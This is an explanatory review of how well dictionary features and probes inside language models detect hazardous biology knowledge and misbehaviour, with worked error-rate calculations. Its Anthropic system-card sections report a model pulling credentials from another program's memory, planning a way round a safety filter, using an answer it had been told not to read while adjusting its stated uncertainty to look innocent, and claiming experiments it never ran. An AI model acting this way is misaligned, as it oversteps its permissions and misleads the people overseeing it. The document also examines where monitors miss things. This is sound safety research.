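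Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on its tests of the model, gives the most detailed published examples of dictionary features in agent work. Anthropic trained a dictionary on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on a task's scoring. It recorded each feature's highest value in transcripts sampled during training and flagged those in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.

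Many flags had uninteresting causes, such as the model reading about a concept or writing a story in which a character mentioned it. Anthropic used Claude to group the flagged transcripts, removed the groups with such causes, and reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand. In one remaining transcript, the model searched a file system for the criteria that would determine its score while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active.

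The researchers also examined sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which the model had taken excessive or destructive actions. In one, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for security risks and data leaks fired at the start of the search and fired more strongly as the search continued. In another, a safety filter blocked a setting the model tried to put in a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote the plan, although the text did not refer to concealment or evasion.

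That last case is particularly relevant to auditing because the features responded to what the agent was doing even without the usual words. But Anthropic gives these as case studies and does not report how often the features missed similar behaviour. The flagging method alone could not measure this, because it would not send reviewers a transcript in which no monitored feature activated. The dictionary came from a snapshot of the model taken during its later training, and the card does not describe any training on a hazard corpus.

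Taking the highest value in a transcript also makes the result depend on length, as it did for the Gemini probes. If a feature exceeds its cut-off by accident on one token in a million, a 1,000-token transcript has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and a 100,000-token transcript has a nearly 10% chance. A cut-off based on short transcripts would therefore flag too many long ones, while one based on long transcripts could miss weaker signals in short ones.

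Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes further automated monitoring of internal activations for signs that the model recognised misbehaviour or testing without mentioning it. Anthropic concludes that the model represents some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. For biology, the card lists a different safeguard for Fable 5, a set of classifiers that respond when they detect the subject.

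## Whether a feature tracks the hazard, the subject or the vocabulary

A feature can fire in every language and format and still be a poor hazard detector, because it may respond to biology in general. Researchers usually choose hazard features by comparing dangerous text with harmless text, and the two sets nearly always differ in more than danger. They may also differ in subject, vocabulary or register (the style typical of a kind of text, such as a journal article or an exam). A feature that responds to any of these differences will separate the two sets, so researchers can't tell from a good score which difference it responds to.

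Testing a feature on other kinds of text can reveal what it tracks. Suppose an auditor chooses features by comparing hazardous biology papers with ordinary web pages. The table shows how four idealised features would behave, one each for the hazard, biology as a subject, the style of a scientific paper, and the word "pathogen".

| Text | Hazard | Subject | Register | Word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous paper (used to choose features) | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
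| Ordinary web page (used to choose features) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Harmless paper on plant growth | Silent | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| Film review that mentions a pathogen | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| Hazardous question in everyday words | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |

The subject feature would raise false alarms on harmless biology but carry over well to new wording or a new language. An auditor who tested it only on translated hazard papers could easily mistake it for a hazard feature. The register and word features would also raise false alarms, and they would miss the hazardous question. Real examples include the academic-formatting feature in Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers, which responded to register, and the web-trained feature for mentions of harm in the refusal study, which was too broad.

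### Why training can favour a cue

The training loss may make cues easier to learn than content. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, make this argument about features that supposedly detect reasoning. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

$v_1$ is the direction of a cue that reliably accompanies reasoning, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ contains everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread over many directions at right angles to $v_1$. With a perfect dictionary that has one feature per direction and an L1 penalty of $\lambda$, the loss is lowest when every coordinate shrinks by $\lambda/2$ and any coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes zero.

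Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the varying part has 100 directions. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The varying part is just as large in total, but each of its coordinates is typically around 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so about 95 of them become zero. The features keep 64% of the cue's squared length but only about 1% of the varying part's. Text about a hazard might have a similar structure if a few technical terms recur while the explanations around them vary.

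Ma and colleagues then tested real dictionaries in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. Inserting a few words associated with a feature into unrelated text activated 45–90% of the features. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that did not, so no feature passed every test.

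These tests were strict. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest effect. A deliberate search for counterexamples also doesn't measure how often a feature fails on ordinary text. Still, the features came from the same kind of comparison researchers use to find hazard features.

Linear probes can learn the same cues. *False Sense of Security* describes probes trained to tell malicious requests from ordinary instructions. The researchers had a language model replace the harmful part of each malicious request with something innocent while keeping the phrasing. On one dataset, a probe for Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.5% of the time before the change, but it recognized only 20.6% of the innocent versions as harmless. After the language model also rephrased the innocent versions, accuracy rose to 96.0%, so the probe had largely learned how the malicious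 requests were phrased. Probes also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

### Virology against general biology

Researchers can remove most differences in register by taking both sets from the same kind of text. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, did this with samples of 5,000 entries from WMDP's two biology corpora, both of which come from scientific papers. They used general dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B and compared each feature's activity in two ways:

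$$\Delta = n_{hazard} - n_{general}, \qquad \rho = \frac{A_{hazard}}{A_{general} + \epsilon}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a corpus on which the feature fires, $A$ is the sum of the feature's values in that corpus, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. They took the features with the largest $\Delta$ and discarded those with a low $\rho$.

Both the difference and the ratio are necessary because some features fire constantly. A feature that fires on 9,000 hazard tokens and 8,500 general ones has a difference of 500, while one that fires on 400 and 10 has a difference of 390. If every firing has the same strength, their ratios are about 1.06 and 40, so a cut-off of 3 would remove the first feature and keep the second.

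Ashuach and colleagues sorted features into three groups. Target features fire mainly on the hazard corpus, benign features fire mainly on general biology, and shared features fire often on both. In a late layer of Llama, all the target features they list have labels about infection or immunity, while the benign features have labels such as brain science, clinical research and chemical processes.

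Comparing the hazard corpus with general biology can't establish the paper's claim that the target features capture harmful biosecurity concepts. The hazard corpus consists of expert-level virology, so a feature for viruses would separate it from general biology even if the feature fired equally on harmless virology. Gemma's target group includes a feature for vaccines and another for the effects of COVID-19 on daily life, and both would presumably fire on a clinic's leaflets. The corpora also differ in vocabulary by design. WMDP's developers screened the general papers with a list of hazard keywords, so a feature that responded only to one of those keywords would look highly selective.

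Feature labels can also be misleading. Half of the ten target features listed for one layer of Gemma have labels unrelated to disease: flowers, financial crises, economic inequality, ongoing processes and identification codes. Ashuach and colleagues found that the "flowers" feature also fired on text about viruses, and the "financial crises" feature also fired on reports of poisoning and terrorism. They suggest that these features mix several concepts or that the labels are incomplete. An auditor who selected features by their labels would have missed both features.

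The shared group mostly contains features for formatting and document structure. Both corpora have much the same register, so comparing them largely cancels out the effect of register. If the harmless set had been chat messages, some of these features would probably have counted as target features. The group also includes features labelled as music and film. These are among the features that fire most often on biology papers, so their labels clearly don't describe what they respond to there.

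Features that fire on both corpora may still matter for an audit, because dangerous knowledge can rely on laboratory methods that ordinary research also uses. An auditor who monitored only the target group would see that a text concerns infectious disease but could miss how ordinary methods combine into something dangerous.

### Dictionaries trained on hazard text

DeLeeuw's *BioRefusalAudit* (May 2026) examined the difference between hazardous and ordinary biology more directly, though it was one author's weekend project and analysed features in only two small models. DeLeeuw released three dictionaries trained on WMDP text, each with 6,144 features, 32 of them active per token. The training loss included a contrastive term meant to separate the representations of hazardous and harmless text.

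| Model | Hazard text in training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | About 222 samples from the hazard corpus | Kept the hazard tiers separate during training |
| Gemma 2 2B | WMDP text and the project's 75 test prompts | Reconstructed activations well but lost the separation |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 22 prompts | Had too few hazard examples to learn a separation |

The second dictionary's reconstruction loss fell from 2.65 to 0.004, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately without distinguishing hazard from ordinary biology. The results are otherwise hard to interpret. They are based on the contrastive loss during training, which stayed at 0.060 for the first dictionary and fell almost to zero for the second. DeLeeuw takes this fall to mean that the second dictionary stopped separating hazard from ordinary biology, but a loss near zero normally means that training has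 achieved its aim. DeLeeuw also writes that the domain training barely changed this loss, and reports no test of either Gemma 2 dictionary on new text.

The project's main results for Gemma 2 come from Google's general dictionary. DeLeeuw selected features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Many of the features that best separated the higher and lower hazard tiers encoded generic technical and governance vocabulary.

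The wording of the prompts may explain this. The original prompts described types of questions instead of asking specific ones, so they read more like a policy document than a chat. Gemma 2 gave evasive answers to all 22 original prompts in the highest tier and refused none. DeLeeuw then used another language model to write 100 explicit questions for that tier, and Gemma 2 refused 67 and answered 33.

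DeLeeuw also tested 100 generated questions from each of the other tiers and recorded when groups of "refusal" and "hazard" features were active. Dual-use biology is knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications. The table is based on the assumption that each of DeLeeuw's flags marks only the type of reply it is named after.

| Tier | Answered | Answered, refusal features active | Refused | Refused, hazard features active |
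|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign biology | 84 | 82 | 16 | 5 |
| Dual-use biology | 76 | 76 | 24 | 19 |
| Close to real hazard | 33 | 33 | 67 | 39 |

The refusal features were active on 82 of the 100 benign questions even though the model answered them. DeLeeuw suggests that these features may detect biology rather than hazard. But they were active on nearly every answered question in all three tiers, and the tiers contained no questions about other subjects, so the features might respond to almost any text.

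The number of refusals on which the hazard features were active rose from 5 in the benign tier to 39 in the tier closest to real hazard, partly because the model refused more questions in the higher tiers. As a share of refusals, the features were active on 31% in the benign tier, 79% in the dual-use tier and 58% in the tier closest to real hazard. The share was therefore not highest in the most dangerous tier, although the first two percentages come from only 16 and 24 refusals.

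To compare the model's replies with its features, DeLeeuw used a divergence score:

$$D = 1 - \cos(f,\ T^{\top}s)$$

The vector $f$ contains the activity of five feature groups, and $s$ describes the reply, for example as an answer or a refusal. The matrix $T$ maps $s$ to the feature activity expected with that reply. A high score means the feature activity doesn't match the reply.

DeLeeuw first fitted $T$ to the same 75 prompts used to test the score. Prompts in the most hazardous tier averaged 0.669 and benign prompts 0.467 (Cohen's d = 1.29). After calibration on prompts with a different framing, the most hazardous tier scored almost one standard deviation *below* the benign one (d = −0.967). This reversal is in the combined score and doesn't show that any single feature changed what it responds to. But an auditor who combines several features could reach opposite conclusions about the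 same model, depending on the calibration prompts.

Among the explicit questions closest to real hazard, framing made little difference to the score. The average was 0.733 for educational framing, 0.717 for role-play, 0.707 for direct questions and 0.698 for obscure wording, with 23 to 27 questions in each group.

One prominent result used a dictionary trained on WMDP text. On Gemma 4, the score averaged 0.896 for answered prompts and 0.249 for refused ones, with no overlap. Scores barely varied within each group, with standard deviations of only 0.001 and 0.004. The score depends on the reply as well as the features, so almost identical feature activity on every prompt would produce this pattern. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary detected anything about the prompts.

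### Hazard or family resemblance in proteins and genomes

Models that process proteins or DNA allow a more direct test of whether a detector has learned a shortcut. Related proteins have similar sequences, so a detector may flag a new toxin only because it resembles one in the training data. A random split can put related sequences in both the training and test data, while a similarity split groups them and puts each whole group in one or the other. If the detector scores lower on the similarity split, part of its score on the random split came from resemblance between related sequences.

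The equivalent for text would be to keep whole hazardous topics out of the data used to choose features. Neither Ashuach and colleagues nor DeLeeuw did this, but Fomin's test with held-out collections of prompts was similar.

In *VFUSE*, Yu and Olson (2026) trained dictionaries on RFdiffusion3, a model that designs proteins, and RoseTTAFold3, a model that predicts how they fold. They fitted classifiers to separate hazardous proteins from harmless ones of similar length, using either raw activations or dictionary features. They divided the 275 proteins into five test groups. The table gives the average AUROC at some of the layers (called blocks) they tested.

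| Model and block | Input | Random split | Similarity split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model, block 6 | Raw activations | 0.722 | 0.592 |
| Design model, block 6 | Features | 0.717 | 0.599 |
| Design model, block 12 | Raw activations | 0.863 | 0.763 |
| Design model, block 12 | Features | 0.877 | 0.817 |
| Folding model, block 16 | Raw activations | 0.776 | 0.776 |
| Folding model, block 16 | Features | 0.774 | 0.758 |

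Under the similarity split, the classifiers at block 6 of the design model lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. The feature-based classifier at block 12 lost only about a sixth. This suggests that the later block represents something shared by hazardous proteins from different families, and that the classifier can detect it from the dictionary's features.

It is less certain whether features are better than raw activations. They led by 0.054 at block 12, but the feature-based classifier's score varied much more than that between test groups, from 0.717 to 0.982. Features had no clear advantage at the other blocks on this dataset. On a larger set of 1,200 sequences, tested only in the folding model, they led by 0.041 at one block and 0.017 at another under the similarity split.

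Single features are closer to what an auditor would monitor, and the best one at block 12 had an AUROC of 0.819. Yu and Olson calculated this over the whole dataset without separating families, so the feature may still recognise a family rather than the hazard. They illustrate their four leading features on proteins from four hazard classes. These pictures could come from features that respond to many kinds of hazard or from features that each recognise one family.

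A small drop in AUROC can also hide a large drop in the detection rate. *SafeBench-Seq* (Khan, 2025) classified 854 proteins from simple chemical properties, without using a model's activations. The best classifier's AUROC fell from 0.953 under a random split to 0.919 under a similarity split. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of harmless proteins, it caught 26.7% of hazardous proteins under the random split but 12.1% under the similarity split. Both percentages have wide margins of error, but the comparison is relevant to any monitor that must raise few false alarms.

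In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) controlled for a different shortcut in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. They looked for genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and matched each one with a control of similar length and chemical composition from the same genome, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the organism. No genome appeared in both the training and test data. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.888, and an attention probe 0.977. For genes linked to bacterial virulence, a linear probe scored 0.833, with controls from the same species and no species in both the training and test data.

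Guntoro and colleagues do not report splitting their data by gene similarity, so they have no results comparable to those in the right-hand column of the table above. Closely related resistance genes can occur in different genomes, and some may have appeared in both the training and test data. The probes may therefore have recognised familiar gene families regardless of the organism.

In another test, Guntoro and colleagues changed the harmless comparison set. They trained probes to recognise resistance to one class of drug, using genes for resistance to other classes as negative examples, then tested the probes against unrelated genes. AUROC generally stayed above 0.95, so the probes had not simply learned to detect any functional gene. The exception was the probe for one drug class, which scored 0.783 against virulence genes, though that comparison had only 31 negative examples.

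The researchers also tried an existing dictionary for Evo 2 and found features that activated more strongly on genes for resistance to one class of antibiotic. They used the same data to choose these features and to display them, so the result is only suggestive. On short DNA fragments, the dictionary's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the error from replacing the activations with zeros. The supervised probes were more consistent, and a linear probe still had an AUROC of 0.898 on short fragments without retraining. The comparison favoured the probes because the researchers trained them for this task but took the dictionary from elsewhere.

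A test on unfamiliar species can still give a misleading result if it uses only one group of them. Tai (2025), in *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, used activations from an earlier Evo model to predict resistance to one antibiotic from whole genomes, keeping entire species out of the training data. One method summarised each genome with overall statistics, and another preserved local patterns. With the overall statistics, a genome's closest matches were mostly from the same or related species, which suggests that the summary tracked ancestry more than resistance.

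On one group of unfamiliar species, a classifier that copies the labels of the closest matches had an AUROC of 0.515 with the overall statistics and 0.926 with the local patterns. On a second group, most classifiers did better with the overall statistics. Tai attributes this difference to how the two groups acquired resistance, some through compact sets of genes that spread between species and others through changes scattered across the genome.

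## What a firing or silent feature tells an auditor

An auditor wants to know how likely it is that a model is using dangerous knowledge, given that a feature fired or stayed silent. That depends on how likely this was before checking the feature, on the feature's sensitivity, and on its false-alarm rate (the share of texts without the knowledge that still make it fire). A change of language, format or subject can alter both the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate.

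### What silence is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent's transcript draws on a hazardous subject. If $\pi$ is this prior probability, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after the feature stays silent:

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts use the knowledge, and the feature has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The feature misses five of the 100 and is also silent on 891 of the other 900. A transcript on which the feature is silent therefore has a 5 in 896 chance of using the knowledge, or about 0.6%. If the sensitivity is only 50% on this kind of text, the feature misses 50, and the chance is 50 in 941, or about 5%.

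| Sensitivity | Chance of hazard after silence | Chance of hazard after firing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 91% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 89% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 85% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 53% |

A feature's silence quickly becomes weaker evidence as its sensitivity falls. Lowering the 10% to 1% requires a sensitivity of about 91%, and lowering it to 0.1% requires about 99%.

Sensitivities of 95% and 50% are both realistic. Average sensitivity was above 90% for some dictionaries when researchers tested features on text imitating the features' own examples, but the three Claude features that Anthropic tested on ordinary text missed most of the relevant snippets. An auditor therefore can't assume, without evidence, that a sensitivity measured on familiar text holds on new text. If the auditor thinks 95% and 50% are equally likely, a silent feature leaves a 3% chance of hazard, about five times the chance if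 sensitivity is known to be 95%.

Good evidence that a feature works on a new kind of text requires more than a few examples of that kind. A feature with a true sensitivity of 86% would still fire on all 20 texts in a hazardous test set about 5% of the time. Ruling out a sensitivity below 95% with the same confidence requires around 60 hazardous texts without a miss.

Checking more text from the same source may not help much. Suppose a project contains ten files in one language, and there is a 10% chance that all of them use the knowledge. The feature has an average sensitivity of 50% and is silent on every file. If its misses were independent, the chance that the files use the knowledge would fall to about 0.01%. But the average might be 50% because the feature detects 95% of cases in half of all languages and 5% in the rest. If the auditor doesn't know which group this language belongs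 to, the chance after ten silent files is still about 3.5%.

### What an alarm is worth

In the table, a firing feature remains strong evidence even at a sensitivity of 50%, because the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. On unfamiliar text, the false-alarm rate can also rise. The chemistry dictionary, for instance, had nearly twice as many active features on general text as the dictionary it came from. With a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a firing feature raises the chance from 10% to only 53%.

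The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless texts the auditor used to measure it. A feature that responds to biology in general might fire on 1% of ordinary web pages but on 80% of harmless transcripts from a biology laboratory. If 10% of that laboratory's transcripts were hazardous and the feature fired on 95% of those, a transcript on which it fired would still have only a 12% chance of being hazardous.

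Most deployed models rarely encounter real hazards, which makes alarms much less reliable. Suppose 1 in 10,000 texts uses the hazardous knowledge, the feature's sensitivity is 95% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. In a million texts, the feature catches 95 of the 100 hazardous ones but also fires on 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the feature would have to fire on no more than about 1 harmless text in 10,500.

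An alarm is still useful as a first filter. It leaves about 10,000 texts for closer review instead of a million, and each is roughly 94 times as likely to be hazardous as a text picked at random. But the auditor needs a second check that is practical to run on that many texts, and that check can't recover hazardous texts the feature missed.

When hazards are rare, silence also looks more reassuring than it is. At 95% sensitivity, about 1 silent text in 198,000 is hazardous, and at 50% about 1 in 20,000 is. Both rates are low mainly because few texts were hazardous to begin with. The less sensitive monitor still misses 50 of the 100 hazardous texts, while the other misses 5.

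### Knowledge that censored models hide

In most audits nobody knows the right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a silent feature has missed something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses a setting where the answer is known. Chinese developers train their language models to avoid or misrepresent certain political subjects. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, so they must have at least some of the knowledge. The test has 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong, with more than 1,500 facts that truthful answers could include.

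The researchers trained a dictionary of about 65,000 features, 160 of them active per token, on a middle layer. The training text was 500 million tokens, 90% from ordinary web pages and 10% from chatbot conversations. The researchers added no text on the censored subjects, so the setup is realistic for an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding.

The researchers also generated the feature labels from a separate collection, after removing every passage that contained keywords related to the censored subjects. Otherwise, a label could reveal a secret just because the feature's example passages came from an article about it, and the dictionary would only be working as a search engine for its own text.

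For each question, they began the model's reply with a rewording of the question and recorded the features on those opening tokens. They then gave each feature a score:

$$\text{score}(f) = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\big(a_f(i) - \mu_f\big)\right)\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $S$ is the set of opening tokens, $a_f(i)$ is the feature's value on token $i$, $\mu_f$ is its average value on ordinary text, and $d_f$ is the share of ordinary tokens on which it fires. The score is higher for features that rise well above their average on the opening tokens and rarely fire on ordinary text. If two features exceed their averages by the same amount, one that fires on a thousandth of ordinary tokens scores three times as high as one that fires on a tenth.

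A few features seemed to add information. A feature for handing out leaflets fired on a question about how Falun Gong practitioners abroad organise protests and awareness campaigns, and practitioners do often hand out leaflets. Two features related to protests fired on a question about the symbols people use to remember June 4, 1989. The protest features are better evidence, because that question gives only a date, while the Falun Gong question already mentions campaigns. Most of the other features were closely tied to the words that activated them, so an auditor would learn little from them beyond what was in the question.

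Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that dictionaries are an effective way to bring out hidden knowledge and left them out of their main comparison, so there is no score to compare with those of simpler methods. The simpler methods did work. Over ten answers to each question, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models normally gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73%. The fine-tuning text didn't contain the facts, so they must already have been in the model.

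The best simple way to spot false answers was to ask the censored model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. A linear probe trained on unrelated statements did about equally well on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. The activations evidently carried some signal about whether an answer was true, but detecting that is different from detecting the missing facts themselves.

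The dictionary may have revealed so little of what the model knew because it lacked the right features. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept would need to appear about once per 65,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting a feature in a dictionary of this size, and most of these subjects are probably much rarer in ordinary web text. Filtering the label text may also have disguised some good features, since a feature specific to Falun Gong would have had few passages left to explain it. Or the model may not yet have recalled the facts while it was processing the opening of its reply.

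### Anthropic's auditing game

Casademunt and colleagues tried dictionaries partly because dictionaries had helped researchers uncover hidden objectives in other models. In one case, a 2025 "auditing game" at Anthropic, researchers investigated a model deliberately given a hidden objective. The result is one of the main reasons to think features can help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

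Marks, who worked on the game, later pointed out that semantic search was a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, and it doesn't require looking inside the model. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, so fewer tasks need interpretability than he had thought.

This makes the success less relevant to an outside auditor. An auditor who has the training data can search it directly, but without it must rely on labels written from other text. That situation is much closer to the censored-model test, where features revealed little. Casademunt and colleagues also warn that behaviour trained into a model for an experiment may be narrowly localised, which could make it easier to find than something the model learned naturally.

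### Discovery against detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that dictionaries succeed at some tasks and fail at others because they are most useful for discovering concepts a researcher could not have named in advance, and less useful for acting on concepts the researcher already has in mind. In their sense, a concept is unknown if nobody knew it was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, surprise is a familiar idea, but a researcher might not know that surprising headlines attract more clicks.

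The failures that Peng and colleagues list all start from a known concept. Besides the sparse-probing benchmark, they cite a study by Wu and colleagues that tested detection of 500 concepts in synthetic text. Four simpler methods beat the dictionary, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present. Peng and colleagues also count an attempt to remove biosecurity knowledge from a model as a negative result. They think detection is hard for dictionaries because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation.

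In the successful cases, researchers didn't start with a concept to look for. In one, they trained a dictionary on embeddings of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and turned those features' labels into hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found them more helpful. In another, researchers studied how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. They found that a feature for "rabbit" was already active when the model had finished the first line, before it wrote the word at the end of the second. They would have had trouble guessing that they should look for this feature.

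Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for monitoring. Once a feature has led a researcher to suspect that a concept matters, the researcher can label texts for that concept directly and test the idea without the feature. If the feature missed half the relevant headlines, the new labels would correct the error. Monitoring has no such step, so the feature's misses go uncorrected.

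The argument is persuasive for features that fire, but less so for silent ones. When a feature fires, an auditor can expose a false lead by checking the hypothesis it suggests, but a feature that never fires leaves no hypothesis to check. An auditor who searches a dictionary for anything suspicious and finds nothing has the same problem as one who monitors a single feature that stays silent, and nobody can measure sensitivity to a concept that hasn't been named.

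An auditor searching for bioweapons knowledge is mostly doing detection, because the subject is known beforehand. For a known target, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing a dictionary with a supervised probe that has access to the same information. They also grade the evidence for a feature's label. Selected examples on which the feature fires are weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen texts with and without the concept are moderate evidence, and tests on counterexamples and close look-alikes provide the strongest evidence. Most hazard features in published studies have only weak support.

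Discovery could still help with parts of a hazard audit, because an auditor might know the general subject but not which methods or specialities a model draws on. A feature could suggest where to look. Peng and colleagues also accept that features may become more useful for known concepts, where they see increasingly positive results, especially when cost matters.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

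In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give dictionary research lower priority, at least in the short term. Poor results on harmful intent prompted the announcement, but Smith and colleagues say those results alone would not have been enough. Other groups had reported failures at probing, unlearning and steering, and the clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. The team argued that if dictionaries were a big advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

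The team had hoped that dictionaries might find a complete set of the concepts a model really uses. By 2025 its members thought current dictionaries were far from this, and they were unsure whether such a set exists. If a dictionary had one reliable feature for every concept, a silent feature would be much stronger evidence that its concept was absent, and an auditor could go through the list and rule things out. Marks calls this hope "enumerative safety" and agrees that people who were counting on it should be disappointed.

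Despite the decision, Smith and colleagues still expected dictionaries to help with exploratory debugging, when a model behaves strangely and nobody knows why. They wanted future research to focus more on known faults, such as absorption and low sensitivity, and less on small gains in reconstruction. Some of them also worked on Gemma Scope 2, which Google released the same year.

### Where labelled data cannot isolate a concept

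Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and he disagrees with the view that such discovery is its main use. He thinks most of the remaining value comes from overseeing a model's thinking when no available data isolates the relevant part of it.

Marks gives the example of a model that might be telling people either what it believes or what they already think is right. When those two answers agree, both kinds of model behave identically. A probe trained only on such questions could learn either one, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. If a dictionary had a separate feature for each, a person could read the labels and choose the right one without examples where the two differ. Marks points to the earlier experiment on biographies, which needed no labelled data isolating gender.

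A commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that this problem would arise often, because the effort that interpretability takes could instead go into creating data that separates the two cases. For hazardous biology, that is partly true. Researchers can match dangerous papers with harmless ones from the same field, as some of the better studies have done. One or two labelled examples in a new language were also often enough to improve a probe's cut-off.

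But some of the relevant data would be dangerous to create or share, and no one can collect examples of every language and format in advance. Marks's argument is strongest in these cases. It also relies heavily on labels, because a person chooses the features by reading their labels. Anyone choosing that way would have passed over the virus feature labelled "flowers" in the *CRISP* study.

Another commenter suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A feature could then match the model's concept very well and still score worse on the benchmark than a probe trained on its labels. Someone trying to predict the model's behaviour might prefer the feature, but an auditor looking for dangerous knowledge usually wants the human definition, because the danger doesn't depend on how the model classifies the text.

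### Anthropic's audits in 2026

Anthropic's system cards show how one developer has used features in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was trying out dictionary features, along with other interpretability methods, as practical tools for assessing Claude Opus 4.6. By April, it was using features on a large scale to monitor Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts.

Anthropic then needed so much filtering because false alarms add up across features. Its cut-off at the top 1% of values flags about one harmless transcript in 100 for each feature. If 50 features raised false alarms independently, about 40% of harmless transcripts would have at least one flag. Anthropic therefore used flags to choose what people should read, and did not treat them as findings. It fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but never trained the model directly on feature values.

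The April card also contains a rare published example of drawing a conclusion from silent features. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the access was accidental. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly. The model then used the answer and adjusted its stated uncertainty to avoid looking suspicious.

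This silence is more informative than usual because the later firing shows that related features could work in the same transcript. It still isn't conclusive, since a feature that responds to having seen an answer may not respond to a plan to find it. Anthropic doesn't report the sensitivity of features that would detect such a plan.

Other cases show that a firing feature may reveal little about a model's intentions. When a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, it emptied them instead, which was a valid solution. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model considered doing this. In the episode where the model searched for credentials, artificially strengthening or weakening a feature for unsafe code reduced the searching. Strengthening it made the model more likely to refuse, while weakening it made the model use ordinary methods. Anthropic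 suggests that such features represent both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong, so the same feature could be active in a model that is about to misbehave and in one that is about to stop.

Anthropic had difficulty tracing changes in behaviour during training to particular features. In some cases it had more success searching the training data for key phrases. Semantic search had similarly done well in the auditing game.

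By September 2026, the white-box section of the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described no dictionary features. Anthropic instead used a natural language autoencoder, which takes the activation on one token and writes an explanation of it in ordinary English. A Claude-based investigator applied it mostly to transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, looking for differences between the model's internal state and what it wrote. In one transcript, the model claimed that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had never run the game, and the explanations described the model as inventing the experiment.

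Written explanations don't require choosing a feature beforehand, but they can be wrong in other ways. The April card warned that a similar tool might invent details, and it gave more weight to concepts that recurred across several tokens. A concept's absence from an explanation is also hard to interpret without a measured miss rate, which the September analysis does not give.

For biological risk, the same card reports human-run tests and automated evaluations of the model's capabilities. From these, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.
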